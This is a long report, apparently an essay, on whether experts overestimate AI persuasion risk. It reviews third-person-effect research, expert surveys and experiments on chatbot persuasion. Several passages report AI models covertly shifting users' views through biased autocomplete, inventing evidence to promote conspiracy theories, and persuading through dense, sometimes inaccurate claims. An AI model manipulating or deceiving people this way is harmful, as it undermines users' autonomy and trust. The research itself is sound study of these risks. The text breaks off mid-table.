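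People can know which of their own answers are shaky and still think that others do worse. Those who rank themselves too high may therefore judge their own ability fairly accurately and underrate everyone else's, as Altay and Acerbi suspected of their participants. A rank compares oneself with others, so an inflated rank can come from misjudging either. The headline studies leave open which error is responsible, a question Douglas and Sutton designed their study to answer.

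Judging headlines also differs from resisting persuasion. A headline is true or false, and a person who distrusts all news will reject the false ones without any special skill. A chatbot can change someone's mind about a policy using only true facts, and spotting falsehoods offers no protection against that. Percentile ranks also don't measure how many points a message would move anyone. The headline studies are good evidence that people misjudge their rank, but they cannot show whether an expert's estimate of a persuasion effect is too high.

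### Writing with an opinionated assistant

Experiments with AI writing assistants measure persuasion directly and record whether people noticed it. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023), people wrote about social media with an assistant whose suggestions favored one side. Both their texts and the opinions they gave in a later survey shifted towards the assistant's side. According to AIhub's *Writing with AI help can shift your opinions* (2023), most participants did not notice that the assistant was biased or was influencing them. Mor Naaman, one of the researchers, said writing this way feels like expressing one's own thoughts with some help. The researchers thought the change in opinion was probably temporary.

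*AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026) describes in detail two follow-up experiments by Sterling Williams-Ceci, Naaman and colleagues. In the first, 1,485 people wrote a short essay about standardized testing in schools. One group wrote without help. A second could press tab to accept suggestions of about 24 words from GPT-3.5, which the researchers had instructed to favor testing. A third read a list of the AI's arguments before writing.

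People who wrote with the assistant ended up nearly half a point closer to its position, on a scale from 1 to 5, than those who wrote alone. That is roughly 12 points on a scale from 0 to 100. They also shifted more than people who had only read the arguments, and the shift appeared even among the roughly 30% who accepted none of the suggestions.

The second experiment used GPT-4 and covered four topics: the death penalty, voting rights for felons, genetically modified organisms and fracking. The researchers had asked the 1,097 participants for their opinions weeks earlier to measure how much each person's views changed. People who wrote with the assistant shifted towards its position, while the control group's views did not change.

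Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues* reports that about three-quarters of those who received suggestions called them "reasonable and balanced". Most denied that the assistant had influenced their thinking or their arguments. Some may have been right, since an average shift doesn't mean that everyone's views changed. But if they were all right, the minority who admitted some influence would have had to change their views a great deal to produce that average.

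In the second experiment, the researchers warned some participants about the bias before they wrote and told others about it right after. Neither group's opinions shifted any less. People can evidently know a tool is biased and still not recognize its effect on them, or not be able to undo it.

*Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026) had a similar result with a purchase. After participants chose between a book and a cash bonus, the researchers debriefed them and let them choose again. In the two persuasion conditions, the share who kept the book fell by only 1.2 and 3.2 percentage points. This is weaker evidence of hidden influence, because someone who learns that a chatbot was trying to sell a book may still want to read it.

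All these experiments support Douglas and Sutton's conclusion about how people judge their own change. They don't test the conclusion about how people judge change in others, because participants weren't asked how much the same assistant would influence other people. Adding that question would be easy, and would show whether people who miss the change in themselves can still predict it in others when the message comes from an AI.

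### Experts' own susceptibility

None of these studies tested AI safety researchers, regulators or journalists. Two experiments on AI advice give some idea of what might happen when such people consult a chatbot, although neither tested specialists working in their own field.

In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, participants judged whether a set of twelve faces looked more sad or more happy, then saw an AI's answer and could change theirs. They did not know that the AI was biased. They changed their answer about 33% of the time when it disagreed with them, and 0.3% of the time when it agreed. These people knew they were following the AI's advice, but they could miss a lasting effect on their own judgment. *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases* tested for such an effect. Participants in a simulated medical diagnosis task first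 worked with a made-up AI that gave biased recommendations. As the title suggests, they repeated its errors when they later worked without it.

Specialists know more than these participants did and may catch errors that a layperson would accept. They may also be more confident that they would notice any influence, but the writing experiments give little reason to trust that confidence. An official who uses a chatbot to summarize the arguments about a bill is in much the same position as the participants who wrote essays with a biased assistant.

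If experts resemble the people in Douglas and Sutton's studies, they are roughly right about how much the public is influenced but underestimate how much they are influenced themselves. Telling them to lower their estimates of the danger to the public would then make those estimates worse. Neither finding comes from studies of experts, but the evidence that people underestimate influence on themselves is stronger. Studies found this error with printed arguments, polls and AI suggestions, and in samples from several countries. The evidence that people are right about others comes mostly from four small studies by Douglas and Sutton, and the polling study contradicts it.

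Experts also face a harder task than those students, who had just read the text and were judging people much like themselves. An expert may have to predict how a message not yet written will affect millions of strangers.

Experts who fail to notice a chatbot's effect on themselves could also underestimate its effect on the public, whereas critics of AI alarm expect them to overestimate it. For example, experts who try a persuasive chatbot and feel unmoved might assume that other people would respond the same way and conclude that it is harmless.

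## Surveys of experts, journalists and politicians

In surveys of thousands of AI researchers, disinformation specialists and decision-makers, most respondents worried a good deal about AI's effect on what the public believes. But none of the AI surveys described below included a question about how easily AI could change the respondent's own mind, so they cannot show directly whether experts have a self-other gap.

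### Disinformation specialists

Weikmann, Wouters and colleagues (2026), in *On the same page?*, came closest. They surveyed 92 people who work against disinformation in Europe: 47 academics, 29 fact-checkers and 16 journalists. They recruited respondents between January and May 2025 through the European Digital Media Observatory, a network that the European Commission co-founded and consults on disinformation policy, so respondents' views may influence the law.

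The experts rated, from 1 to 7, their confidence that they could detect disinformation, that they had the knowledge and skills to work on it, and that they could tell true information from false or misleading information. They averaged 5.49, higher than ordinary citizens have scored on similar scales. Fact-checkers averaged 6.05, academics 5.27 and journalists 5.10.

They also responded to six statements about the risks of AI-generated disinformation. Ninety percent agreed that it will cause confusion about what is real and what is fake, and 69% that it will undermine democratic debate. They were less sure that it will disrupt political decision-making, and 32% neither agreed nor disagreed. Yet most agreed that AI-generated disinformation is part of the moral panics that surround new technologies, while 33% disagreed. The three groups differed significantly on one statement, that people will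 stop believing anything they see. Journalists averaged 5.81 on it, academics 4.85 and fact-checkers 4.62.

Weikmann and colleagues did not set out to measure a self-other gap, though their results look much like one, since people who trust their own judgment seem to expect others to be confused. Their competence questions were about spotting disinformation, not resisting its influence, and they did not ask the experts to rate the public's competence. They compared experts' ratings of themselves with citizens' ratings of themselves (roughly S′ for both groups and O′ for neither, in the notation used earlier). An expert who agreed that AI will cause confusion may also have expected to be confused.

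The experts may also be right to feel competent at detecting disinformation. On average, they had worked on it for seven and a half years and spent about two-thirds of their working time on it. Nobody tested whether they could detect it better than other people.

If self-confidence caused fear for others, the most confident experts should have been the most afraid. The fact-checkers were the most confident, but they had the lowest average on the one statement that divided the groups. This is weak evidence because each group was small and the groups differ in other ways. Fact-checkers tend to see AI-generated disinformation as one of many kinds they deal with, while journalists may have less practice recognizing it.

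*Experts disagree on how to fight AI disinformation* (Loth, Kappes and Pahl, 2026) surveyed 54 specialists, most of them in Europe and North America, between July 2025 and March 2026. They rated the threat from AI-generated text, images, audio and video on a scale from 1 to 7. Political deepfake videos received the highest average rating, 6.31. Asked to choose up to three urgent risks, 78% chose election interference through deepfake video, compared with 46% each for cyberattacks and non-consensual deepfake imagery.

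The 78% figure for election deepfakes is less striking because the list named only six risks. Someone who ticked three at random would have included election deepfakes half the time. The specialists also rated text the least threatening medium overall, at 5.57 compared with 6.19 for video. Persuasive chatbots work mainly through text, so these experts may fear fabricated evidence more than skilful argument.

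Experts disagree about how much influence misinformation had before chatbots. Altay, Berriche and colleagues surveyed 150 academics in December 2022 and January 2023 for *A survey of expert views on misinformation* (2023). Forty percent agreed that misinformation played a decisive role in the outcome of the 2016 US presidential election, and 39% disagreed. Most psychologists agreed (54%, with 26% disagreeing), while most political scientists disagreed (73%, with 14% agreeing).

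The third-person effect alone is unlikely to explain this split, since political scientists presumably trust their own judgment as much as psychologists do. The two fields may rely on different evidence or define "misinformation" differently. Among the psychologists, 72% counted propaganda as misinformation, compared with only 36% of the political scientists. Altay, Berriche and colleagues tested whether such differences in definition explained the differences in opinion, but the result was inconclusive. Whatever the reason, a politician who consults a psychologist about misinformation is likely to hear a more worrying answer than one who consults a political scientist.

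In the same survey, 53% of the academics agreed that "people can tell the truth from falsehoods". The survey had no matching statement about the academics' own ability.

### Global rankings

The International Panel on the Information Environment (IPIE) surveys researchers who study how information spreads in their countries. According to IPIE's *Trust Under Threat* (2025), 72% of 438 researchers expected conditions to get worse, 18 percentage points more than in 2023. In 2026, three in four of 470 experts expected the same, according to the Social Science Research Council's notice *IPIE Global Expert Survey 2026*. Concern about generative AI has increased, but these experts still worry most about unaccountable platforms, which is a concern about exposure more than about how easily people are persuaded.

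People often cite the World Economic Forum's *Global Risks Report 2026* as evidence of what leaders fear. The Forum reports that over 1,300 academics, business people, officials and others in its network responded to its survey in August and September 2025. Misinformation and disinformation ranked second among 33 risks for the period to 2028, fifth for 2026 and fourth for the period to 2036. Every type of respondent, including those in government, saw it as a key risk over the next two years.

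A rank shows how a risk compares with other risks, but not how large respondents think it is. Misinformation topped the two-year list in the previous edition and fell to second because economic confrontation between countries rose eight places, so respondents may be no less worried about misinformation than before. The category also includes falsehoods that involve no AI.

### AI researchers

Surveys of AI researchers are larger, but few of their questions concern public opinion. The highest figure on those questions is from *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), for which Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues asked 1,345 researchers in 2023 how much concern eleven scenarios deserved over the next thirty years. 79% answered "substantial" or "extreme" for the manipulation of large-scale public opinion trends. Only the spread of false information, for example through deepfakes, worried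 more of them, at 86%.

In *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) got a very different figure with an open question. They surveyed 4,260 researchers in the summer of 2024 and asked what one thing worried them most about AI. Of the answers, 1.9% were about manipulation and 8.8% were about misinformation. Both results can be right, because a researcher may think manipulation deserves substantial concern and still worry more about jobs or criminals. When the same researchers chose harms from a list, disinformation was among their top three, as it was for the British public in an earlier survey.

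Among these researchers, 5.4% worried most that non-experts misunderstand AI, and 3.0% that people use it uncritically. O'Donovan and colleagues also asked whether most people fail to understand AI's potential risks, and whether computer scientists are best placed to understand those risks. A computer scientist who agrees with both believes that his profession knows more about AI than the public does, but not necessarily that it is more resistant to persuasion.

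General pessimism about AI does not explain the worry about false information. Only 9% of the researchers thought that AI's risks outweigh its benefits, compared with 28% of the British public. *Do as I Say, Not as You Do* (2026) similarly reports that AI practitioners were more likely than the public to view AI's long-term impact favorably (33% versus 10%), yet inaccurate information was still one of the most pressing concerns.

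The most recent large survey with a question about influence on opinion is *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), a Delphi study of 272 experts on AI risk. Between September and November 2025, the experts gave ratings in up to three rounds and could revise them after seeing one another's anonymous ratings and reasons. Of those asked which three of 24 risks concerned them most over the next five years, 22.1% included disinformation and influence, making it the third most common choice. If they had chosen at random, each risk would have been picked by 12.5%.

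Two of the study's other results are easy to misread as estimates of AI persuasion risk. The experts put the chance that false information would cause a catastrophe within five years at 12.8%, but the definition they were given covers falsehoods that AI systems spread inadvertently. They gave 21.5% for "dangerous capabilities", a category that includes persuasion and manipulation but also weapons development, cyberattacks and several other abilities, so there is no way to tell how much of that figure is due to persuasion.

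The experts also rated how vulnerable different groups are to each risk, on a scale from 1 to 5. AI users and members of the public affected by AI received median ratings of 4 to 5 for nearly all 24 risks, while AI developers typically received 3 to 4. Any AI developers on the panel were therefore close to comparing themselves with the public. But Saeri and colleagues defined vulnerability as exposure to a risk and the harm it would do, not as susceptibility to persuasion. A developer who mainly risks a lawsuit may really be less vulnerable than a member of the public who could lose a job.

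### Politicians and journalists

Dominic Lasorsa's *Real and Perceived Effects of "Amerika"* (1989) examined the third-person effect using an American television drama about a Soviet takeover of the United States. People who thought they knew a lot about politics were more likely to show the effect, but people who actually knew a lot were not. Chen and Chiu's result for self-rated AI literacy fits this pattern. If the pattern also holds for professionals, experts' confidence in their knowledge will predict the size of the effect better than their actual knowledge does, and researchers would need to measure the two separately.

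Jonathan Cohen, Yariv Tsfati and Tamir Sheafer surveyed members of the Israeli parliament for *The Influence of Presumed Media Influence in Politics* (2008). Those who thought the media had more influence on the public made more effort to appear in the news. This is a correlation, and politicians who crave media attention may convince themselves that it matters. The finding still suggests that politicians' beliefs about the media's influence on the public (O′ in the earlier notation) can affect what they do, whether or not they think themselves immune.

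More recent work shows that politicians have a low opinion of how voters decide. Jack Lucas, Lior Sheffer and colleagues interviewed nearly a thousand politicians in eleven countries for *Politicians' Theories of Voting Behavior* (2024), and asked more than twelve thousand citizens the same questions. Politicians mostly thought policy plays little part in how people vote, while citizens had a more flattering view of voters.

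Politicians can have a low opinion of voters without thinking they are easy to persuade. A politician who thinks people vote out of party loyalty should expect a chatbot's arguments about tax or immigration to win few votes. One who thinks voters know little about politics might expect them to believe whatever they heard last, or to pay no attention at all. Researchers would have to ask politicians directly how much influence they think AI has.

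Hardly anyone seems to have surveyed politicians about AI persuasion risk. Only three of the 54 specialists in the survey by Loth and colleagues were policymakers or regulators, and the government respondents in the Global Risks survey are not necessarily politicians.

In *Exploring Journalists' Perceptions of Media Impact* (2008), Tsfati and Oren Livio surveyed Israeli journalists and found that they too thought the media had considerable influence. This belief is flattering to journalists because it makes their work seem more important. It could lead them to overestimate the effect of AI-generated content on the public, even if they thought it influenced journalists just as much.

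News coverage of AI may also alarm people. Yan, Morrow and colleagues (2025), in *The origin of public concerns over AI supercharging misinformation*, surveyed 1,000 American adults in August 2023. People who followed news about AI more often were more likely to worry about AI misinformation in the coming presidential election, while having used AI tools made no significant difference. This may be because worried people seek out more news. But if coverage does cause worry, politicians and journalists would be among the most affected, because they read a great deal of news.

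### Other reasons for experts to worry

At least four explanations other than the third-person effect fit what the surveys found.

Experts may be thinking of future systems. Grace and colleagues asked about the next thirty years, so experiments with current chatbots cannot show that their respondents were wrong. In the Global Risks survey, adverse outcomes of AI ranked 30th for the next two years but fifth for the next ten. Misinformation ranked slightly lower over the longer period. *AI Persuasion as a Threat to Human Control* (Levy, Yang and Pelrine, 2026) asked eight researchers how far AI could sway the staff of AI companies within two years. Six said that some of their answers would be higher for a longer period.

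Professional incentives could push estimates up or down. A disinformation researcher may find it easier to get funding to study a serious threat than a minor one, and an alarming story attracts more readers than a reassuring one. But AI companies have reason to play down the danger, and O'Donovan and colleagues found that researchers in companies were more likely than others to say that the public worries too much about AI's risks. In the survey by Weikmann and colleagues, fact-checkers were no more worried than academics, even though fact-checkers' jobs depend on disinformation.

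People who already consider AI persuasion dangerous are more likely to study it and to answer a survey about it. Loth and colleagues contacted 454 people and received 54 responses, and they acknowledge that this may have inflated the threat ratings. Saeri and colleagues, who let some participants nominate themselves, give a similar warning. The third-person effect could also influence who becomes an expert, because someone who thinks other people are gullible has more reason to make a career of protecting them. A survey could then find that experts consider others much more persuadable than themselves, a view they held before they learned anything about AI.

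Some experts may set their estimates high on purpose. Yoshua Bengio and colleagues acknowledge in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* that researchers understand little about how AI manipulation works or how strong its effects are under realistic conditions. An official who has to act before the evidence is available can reasonably prepare for stronger effects than she expects. Ratings of "concern" or "threat" can't show whether she has done this, because they combine how likely something is with how bad it would be. Grace and colleagues say their results cannot separate the two.

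*Why They're Worried* (2023) reports interviews with people who had signed an open letter calling for a pause in AI development. One, Barto, feared that propagandists would use AI to "manipulate the political landscape". Others feared that competition would lead companies to release powerful systems too hastily. These are worries about what propagandists and companies will do, and people can hold them without believing that the public is especially gullible. But such accounts are limited evidence of what causes the worries, because people don't always know why they believe something, and few would give their low opinion of others as the reason.

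### What a survey would have to ask

To tell these explanations apart, researchers would need to ask experts for estimates that can be compared with measured effects. They could describe a case, such as a ten-minute conversation in which a current chatbot argues for one side of a policy question. Each expert would then estimate how many points the average adult's opinion would move on a scale from 0 to 100, and how many points their own would move. Because the case assumes that everyone talks to the chatbot, differences in exposure would not affect the estimates.

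The difference between the two answers would be the self-other gap in real units. A third estimate, for the average colleague in the expert's field, would help to interpret that gap. An expert who thinks his colleagues are as hard to persuade as he is may believe that training protects people, whereas one who thinks they are as easy to persuade as the public is making an exception only for himself.

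Further questions would test the other explanations.

| Explanation | What to ask | Answers that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Third-person effect | The effect of a current chatbot on the public and on oneself | The estimate for the public is above both the self-estimate and the measured effect |
| Future capability | The same effect for the chatbots of five years from now | The estimate is accurate for current chatbots and much higher for future ones |
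| Professional incentives | The same effect, with a random half of experts answering anonymously and earning a reward for accuracy | This half gives more accurate estimates |
| Selection into the field | The same effect, put to new entrants and to similar people who chose other fields | New entrants already give higher estimates |
| Deliberate caution | A best estimate, and the effect that officials should prepare for | The best estimate is accurate and the other figure is higher |

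Suppose an expert thinks current chatbots move the average voter by 3 points, expects chatbots in 2031 to move them by 8, and wants election officials to prepare for 15. If she tells a reporter that AI could move voters by 15 points, and experiments then find an effect of 3, she will seem to have overestimated the effect fivefold, even though her estimate for current chatbots was correct.

Even if the answers fit the first row of the table, they would not show that the gap caused the overestimate. Showing that would take an experiment like the one described earlier. More than one explanation can also be true at once. For example, a cautious expert may have chosen the field because she thinks people are gullible.

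Experts are willing to answer questions of this kind. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) describes a survey from May and June 2026 in which a panel forecast financial losses from cybercrime and the chance that one of the ten largest economies would slide into authoritarianism. It will take time to learn how accurate those forecasts were. Forecasts of a persuasion experiment could be checked sooner, possibly within weeks.

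No survey of AI safety researchers appears to have collected estimates of AI's influence on the public and on themselves in the same units. A study as large as the one by Saeri and colleagues would need only two more questions to measure the difference between the two estimates.

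## Controlled experiments on how far language models change minds

Researchers have tested a case very close to the one above, with a chatbot arguing for one side of a policy question for about ten minutes. In the largest experiments, it moved the average person's opinion by 9 to 13 points out of 100. The effect was much smaller when Americans were choosing between presidential candidates, and most of the effect on policy opinions disappeared within months. The regulator in the earlier example expected 8 points, which is slightly too low for some of these results and several times too high for others.

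### Opinions about policy

*The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), published in *Science*, reports three experiments with 76,977 British adults. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI, took part in the research. Participants rated their agreement with statements about one of 707 political issues from 0 to 100, talked with one of 19 language models, and then rated the statements again. The researchers had told the model which side to take. Participants could leave after two exchanges and still be paid, but on average they stayed for seven, or about nine minutes.

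A conversation moved opinion by an average of 9.4 points across all conditions, compared with a control group that had no persuasive conversation. The most persuasive ordinary model, a March 2025 version of OpenAI's GPT-4o, moved it by 11.8 points.

Some participants instead read a 200-word message by the same kind of model. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues report that a static message from GPT-4o had an effect of 6.1 points and one from GPT-4.5 an effect of 6.9. Conversation added 2.9 and 3.6 points, respectively. (The paper gives the increases as 41% and 52%, although 2.9 is 48% of 6.1.) Reading a short message therefore had about two-thirds of the effect of a whole conversation.

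Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues also measured what makes a model more persuasive. They estimate that training a model with ten times as much computing power adds 1.6 points. Changes in later training can matter more. Two versions of GPT-4o, thought to be equal in size, differed by 3.5 points. The researchers built a second model to predict which of at least 12 possible replies would be most persuasive, and had the chatbot send that one. This added 2.3 points for the open models they tested. With this method, a small Llama model that anyone can download became about as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o.

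Personalisation added only 0.4 points, and no method of personalising added more than one point. The methods included giving the model the participant's own explanation of their view and training it on details such as age, gender and party. Many warnings about AI persuasion assume that AI persuades mainly by tailoring messages to each voter. An expert who shares this assumption may still estimate the total effect reasonably well, but would overestimate how much a rule keeping personal data from chatbots would reduce it.

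The researchers estimate that combining the most persuasive model, prompt and training would move opinion by 15.9 points on average and by 26.5 among people who initially disagreed. These figures are the right comparison for forecasts about a determined actor who optimizes a model for persuasion, while the 9.4-point figure is the better one for forecasts about an ordinary chatbot with ordinary instructions.

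### Choosing between candidates

Opinions about candidates can be much harder to change. In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025), 2,306 Americans talked with a chatbot that supported either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump in the 2024 presidential election. Afterwards, the two groups were 2.9 points apart on a scale from 0 (Harris) to 100 (Trump). Likely Trump voters who talked with the pro-Harris chatbot moved 3.9 points towards Harris.

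The same design produced a difference of 10.0 points in Canada's 2025 election and 9.9 points in Poland's between people who heard from chatbots supporting opposing leading candidates. Each figure combines one group's shift to the left with the other's shift to the right, so it isn't directly comparable to the 9.4 points for British policy issues. If both chatbots were equally persuasive, each would have moved its own group by only about 5 points.

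The American result may be smaller because people had already made up their minds about Harris and Trump. Participants' earlier answers and the kind of conversation they had together account for 94% of the variation in their final answers in the United States and 80% in Canada. Lin and colleagues also tested a Massachusetts ballot proposal to legalize psychedelic drugs, which most voters had probably thought about much less. Among 193 people without an extreme view, those who talked with a chatbot arguing for the proposal ended up 22.7 points above those who talked with one arguing against it. That sample is small, but the range from 2.9 to 22.7 points is too wide for one figure to describe how persuasive AI is.

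Vargiu and Nai (2025), in *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, compare these results with political advertising, which they say realistically shifts vote choice by less than one percentage point. The closest American figures are for stated voting intentions, which moved 2.1 percentage points towards Harris after a conversation with the pro-Harris chatbot and 1.4 points towards Trump after one with the pro-Trump chatbot. By this comparison, a conversation shifts the people who have one perhaps two or three times as much as an advertising campaign does.

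### AI against human persuaders

Until recently, the evidence suggested that language models persuade about as well as people do. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) combined 12 comparisons from seven studies, with 17,422 participants, and found a difference of only 0.02 standard deviations between the two. Results varied considerably between studies, and the models ranged from GPT-3 to Claude 3.7 Sonnet. An expert who said in mid-2025 that AI was no better than a person at changing minds was summarizing that evidence fairly.

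*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 18,978 conversations. In the first three, British participants discussed one of ten policy questions by text with either a person or an AI that tried to persuade them, without being told which it was. A control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic. The AI persuaders, which included Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, moved opinion by about 13 points.

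The researchers first tested 132 ordinary people recruited through Prolific. These participants moved their partners by 4.7 points, 8.2 fewer than the AI. The researchers then tested the best 87 people from a four-round tournament in which 1,154 people had competed to persuade strangers. This group moved their partners by 7.2 points, 5.6 fewer than the AI.

The third group was 56 competitive debaters who had all reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, including four world champions. They chose the policy questions themselves, spent an average of eight paid hours preparing, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. They moved opinion by 8.3 points, 4.6 points less than the AI did. In a later experiment, 19 professional canvassers, who had typically held about 10,000 such conversations in their careers, moved opinion by 6.9 points.

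Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues then tried to close the gap by coaching 43 of the human debaters, who practised for eight hours with the AI that had beaten them. The debaters could see the AI's instructions, how much each of their earlier conversations had shifted the other person's view, and what the AI would have written in their place at any point. Afterwards they wrote longer messages and made 54% more factual claims. Their effect rose to 9.7 points, but the increase could have been due to chance, and the AI's effect was still 4.1 points larger.

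The AI normally wrote 294 words per message and replied almost at once, while the coached debaters wrote 54 words and took about a minute and a half. When the researchers limited the AI to about the debaters' message length and speed, it did as well as they did, give or take 1.7 points. Its usual lead seems to come from how much it can write in the time available, rather than from choosing better words.

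The experiment restricted human persuaders in ways that ordinary campaigning does not. The researchers blocked copying and pasting to keep AI-written text out of the human messages, and persuaders could not type while waiting for a reply. A campaign worker with a file of prepared answers could send far more text. The persuaders were also strangers to the people they were talking to, so the results don't show that AI would be more persuasive than a friend or a family doctor.

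World-champion debaters and their fellow finalists changed strangers' views by only about 8 points. The third-person effect predicts that people will overestimate how much a skilled speaker can sway an audience. Anyone who does will also overestimate what it means for an AI to do better, and may take a headline saying that AI has beaten world-champion debaters to mean that it is irresistibly persuasive.

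Researchers have also compared chatbots with campaign advertisements. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, tested seven models in two experiments with 19,145 participants. They counted how many people supported a policy after a conversation with a model, a campaign video or neither. Conversations raised support for letting illegal immigrants pay in-state college tuition by 20.3 percentage points, compared with 13.5 for the video. On the minimum wage, conversations raised opposition to an increase by 13.6 points. The advertisement on that issue failed to load, so Chen and colleagues instead used an estimate of 5.9 points from an earlier study, adjusted for differences between the samples.

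The advertisements lasted 30 to 60 seconds, while the typical conversation took seven turns and included more than 600 words from the chatbot. Comparing them is a fair way to measure what a campaign gets from one completed contact, but it doesn't show that AI is more persuasive per minute of a voter's time. A campaign can also show a 30-second video to many people who would never start the conversation.

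### Why more claims persuade more people

The best-supported explanation for these effects is information density, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues' term for the number of factual claims, true or false, that a persuader makes in a conversation. They told the models to use different strategies, such as telling stories, appealing to the participant's moral values, or supplying facts and evidence. Supplying facts worked best, producing a shift of 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 when the model was only told to be as persuasive as it could. Across strategies, each additional claim was associated with another 0.3 points of persuasion.

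The comparison with human experts fits this explanation. The unrestricted AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, and the slowed-down AI made about 12. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect. Once Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues took the number of claims into account, whether the persuader was human or AI made no significant difference. Lin and colleagues found something similar when they forbade the chatbot to use facts. This cut the difference between the two sides from 10.0 points to about 4 in Canada, and from 9.9 to about 2 in Poland.

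Chen and colleagues, however, used the same instruction to supply facts and found no overall benefit. It helped Claude Sonnet 4.5, but with GPT-5 it cut the effect from 20.4 percentage points to 11.0. Opinions changed more in conversations that urged people to do something, such as calling a representative, but not in those with more sources and numbers. They also point out that a model forbidden to use facts may become worse in other ways. Their study covered only two issues, and their analysis of conversations is correlational, but the results are a good reason not to assume that every model persuades in the same way.

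If models persuade by making many claims, accuracy may suffer. Overall, 81% of the claims in the 2025 experiments were accurate. But when Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues told the March 2025 version of GPT-4o to supply facts, only 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. AISI's *How do AI models persuade?*, a summary for general readers, suggests that a model making many claims may use up the reliable facts and turn to weaker material. The falsehoods themselves don't seem to have helped, since a Llama model told to make things up was no more persuasive than one without that instruction.

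People did not notice the errors, though. In the comparison with experts, the share of a persuader's claims that were false was almost uncorrelated (r = .05) with participants' sense that their partner had lied or made things up. Someone who expects to resist persuasion by spotting false claims is relying on an ability that most of these participants did not show. Specialists might do better on their own subject, but these experiments did not test them.

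### Conspiracy theories

As noted earlier, Costello and colleagues found that a chatbot arguing for conspiracy theories raised belief in them by 13.6 points. When the same chatbot argued against the theories, belief fell by 12.1 points. The two effects did not differ significantly, so arguing for the truth had no clear advantage on average. But 16% of people who heard the case against a theory changed their belief by at least 40 points, compared with 7% of those who heard the case for it.

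The model's instructions made more difference. In one experiment, ordinary GPT-4o raised belief in conspiracy theories by 11.9 points. In the next, Costello and colleagues told it to use only accurate and truthful arguments, and the effect fell to 4.6 points, while its arguments against conspiracy theories worked about as well as before. Some of the drop came from conversations in which the model stopped promoting the theory and argued against it. When it did argue for the theory, it could still mislead people by selecting true facts that suggested a false conclusion.

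Four newer models were allowed to invent evidence. Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4 raised belief in the theory by 16 to 23 points. GPT-5.2 mostly did not follow the instruction and argued against the theory, and belief fell by 14 points. The participants were alike, so a forecast based only on how gullible people are would miss this difference between models.

Two further results are reassuring. After the experiment, a second conversation corrected the false claims and left participants believing the theory less than they had at the start. Costello and colleagues also asked participants to write a social media post about the theory. Arguments against it reduced the share willing to publish a supportive post by 23.9 percentage points, while arguments for it, from the three models that complied, raised that share by only 4 to 9 points, and none of these increases was statistically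 significant. The posts were hypothetical, but a threat model in which each persuaded person persuades others would need better evidence than this.

In these experiments, people who trusted AI more were easier to persuade in either direction, while people who used it often were harder to persuade, and more educated people were slightly harder to persuade. AI researchers who think a chatbot would influence them less than it would influence the public may therefore be partly right. But frequent use is not the same as expertise, and the evidence is a correlation among ordinary Americans who had named a theory they were unsure about.

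### Signing petitions and giving money

Threat models often concern what people do, and effects on action can't be inferred from effects on opinion. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* reports two experiments in which 14,779 British adults talked with a chatbot about a real petition on a subject such as electoral reform or the treatment of pigs. Participants counted as having signed only if they entered their name and email address on the petition's website. The conversation raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second, where support for the petition rose by only 0.15 standard deviations.

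Opinions changed mostly among people who did not already support the petition, while the extra signatures came mostly from those who did. Supplying facts about the issue was among the best strategies for changing opinions and the worst for getting signatures, though it still raised the signing rate by 16.2 percentage points, compared with 23.7 for a mixture of all the strategies.

The researchers found almost no correlation between a condition's effect on opinion and its effect on signing (r = .05 across 15 conditions in the first experiment and .18 across eight in the second). With so few conditions, these figures are imprecise. A rough calculation gives a plausible range of −.5 to .5 for the first and −.6 to .8 for the second. All the strategies also had fairly similar effects on signing, which left little variation for the effects on opinion to correlate with. The results show that nobody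 should confidently predict behaviour from attitude studies, but they don't establish that the two are unrelated.

The last of the experiments with human experts found a similar pattern in charitable donations. It compared Claude Opus 4.6 with 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised money for Save the Children for seven years. After the conversation, participants could give the charity any part of a £1 bonus. Compared with a neutral conversation, the canvassers raised the average donation by 6.6 pence and the AI raised it by 21.3 pence. The claim that AI was more than three times as effective compares these increases, not the total donations. Participants were also deciding what to do with money they had only just received.

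### How much of the effect lasts

In the 2025 British experiments, 36% to 42% of the immediate effect remained a month after participants talked with GPT-4o. Vargiu and Nai report that about a third of the effect on American voters remained after a month.

In September 2026, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues surveyed 2,782 of their participants again, five to ten months after the conversations. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, with a plausible range of 0.4 to 3.3. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero. About four and a half months after the donation experiment, the researchers gave participants another £1, and neither the AI nor the canvassers had any detectable effect on what they did with it.

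These studies used different models and issues, so we can't combine their results into a single curve showing how the effect fades. In all of them, most of the effect disappeared, but some lasted longer than sceptics might have expected. A conversation the day before an election could have nearly its full effect on the vote, while one held the previous winter might have a seventh of it. Many people now talk to chatbots every day, but nobody yet knows whether repeated conversations would sustain the effect or add to it.

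The table sets the main results side by side.

| Study | Outcome | Comparison | Immediate effect | Later effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues | Agreement with a policy, 0–100 | No persuasive conversation | 9.4 points | 36–42% left after one month (GPT-4o) |
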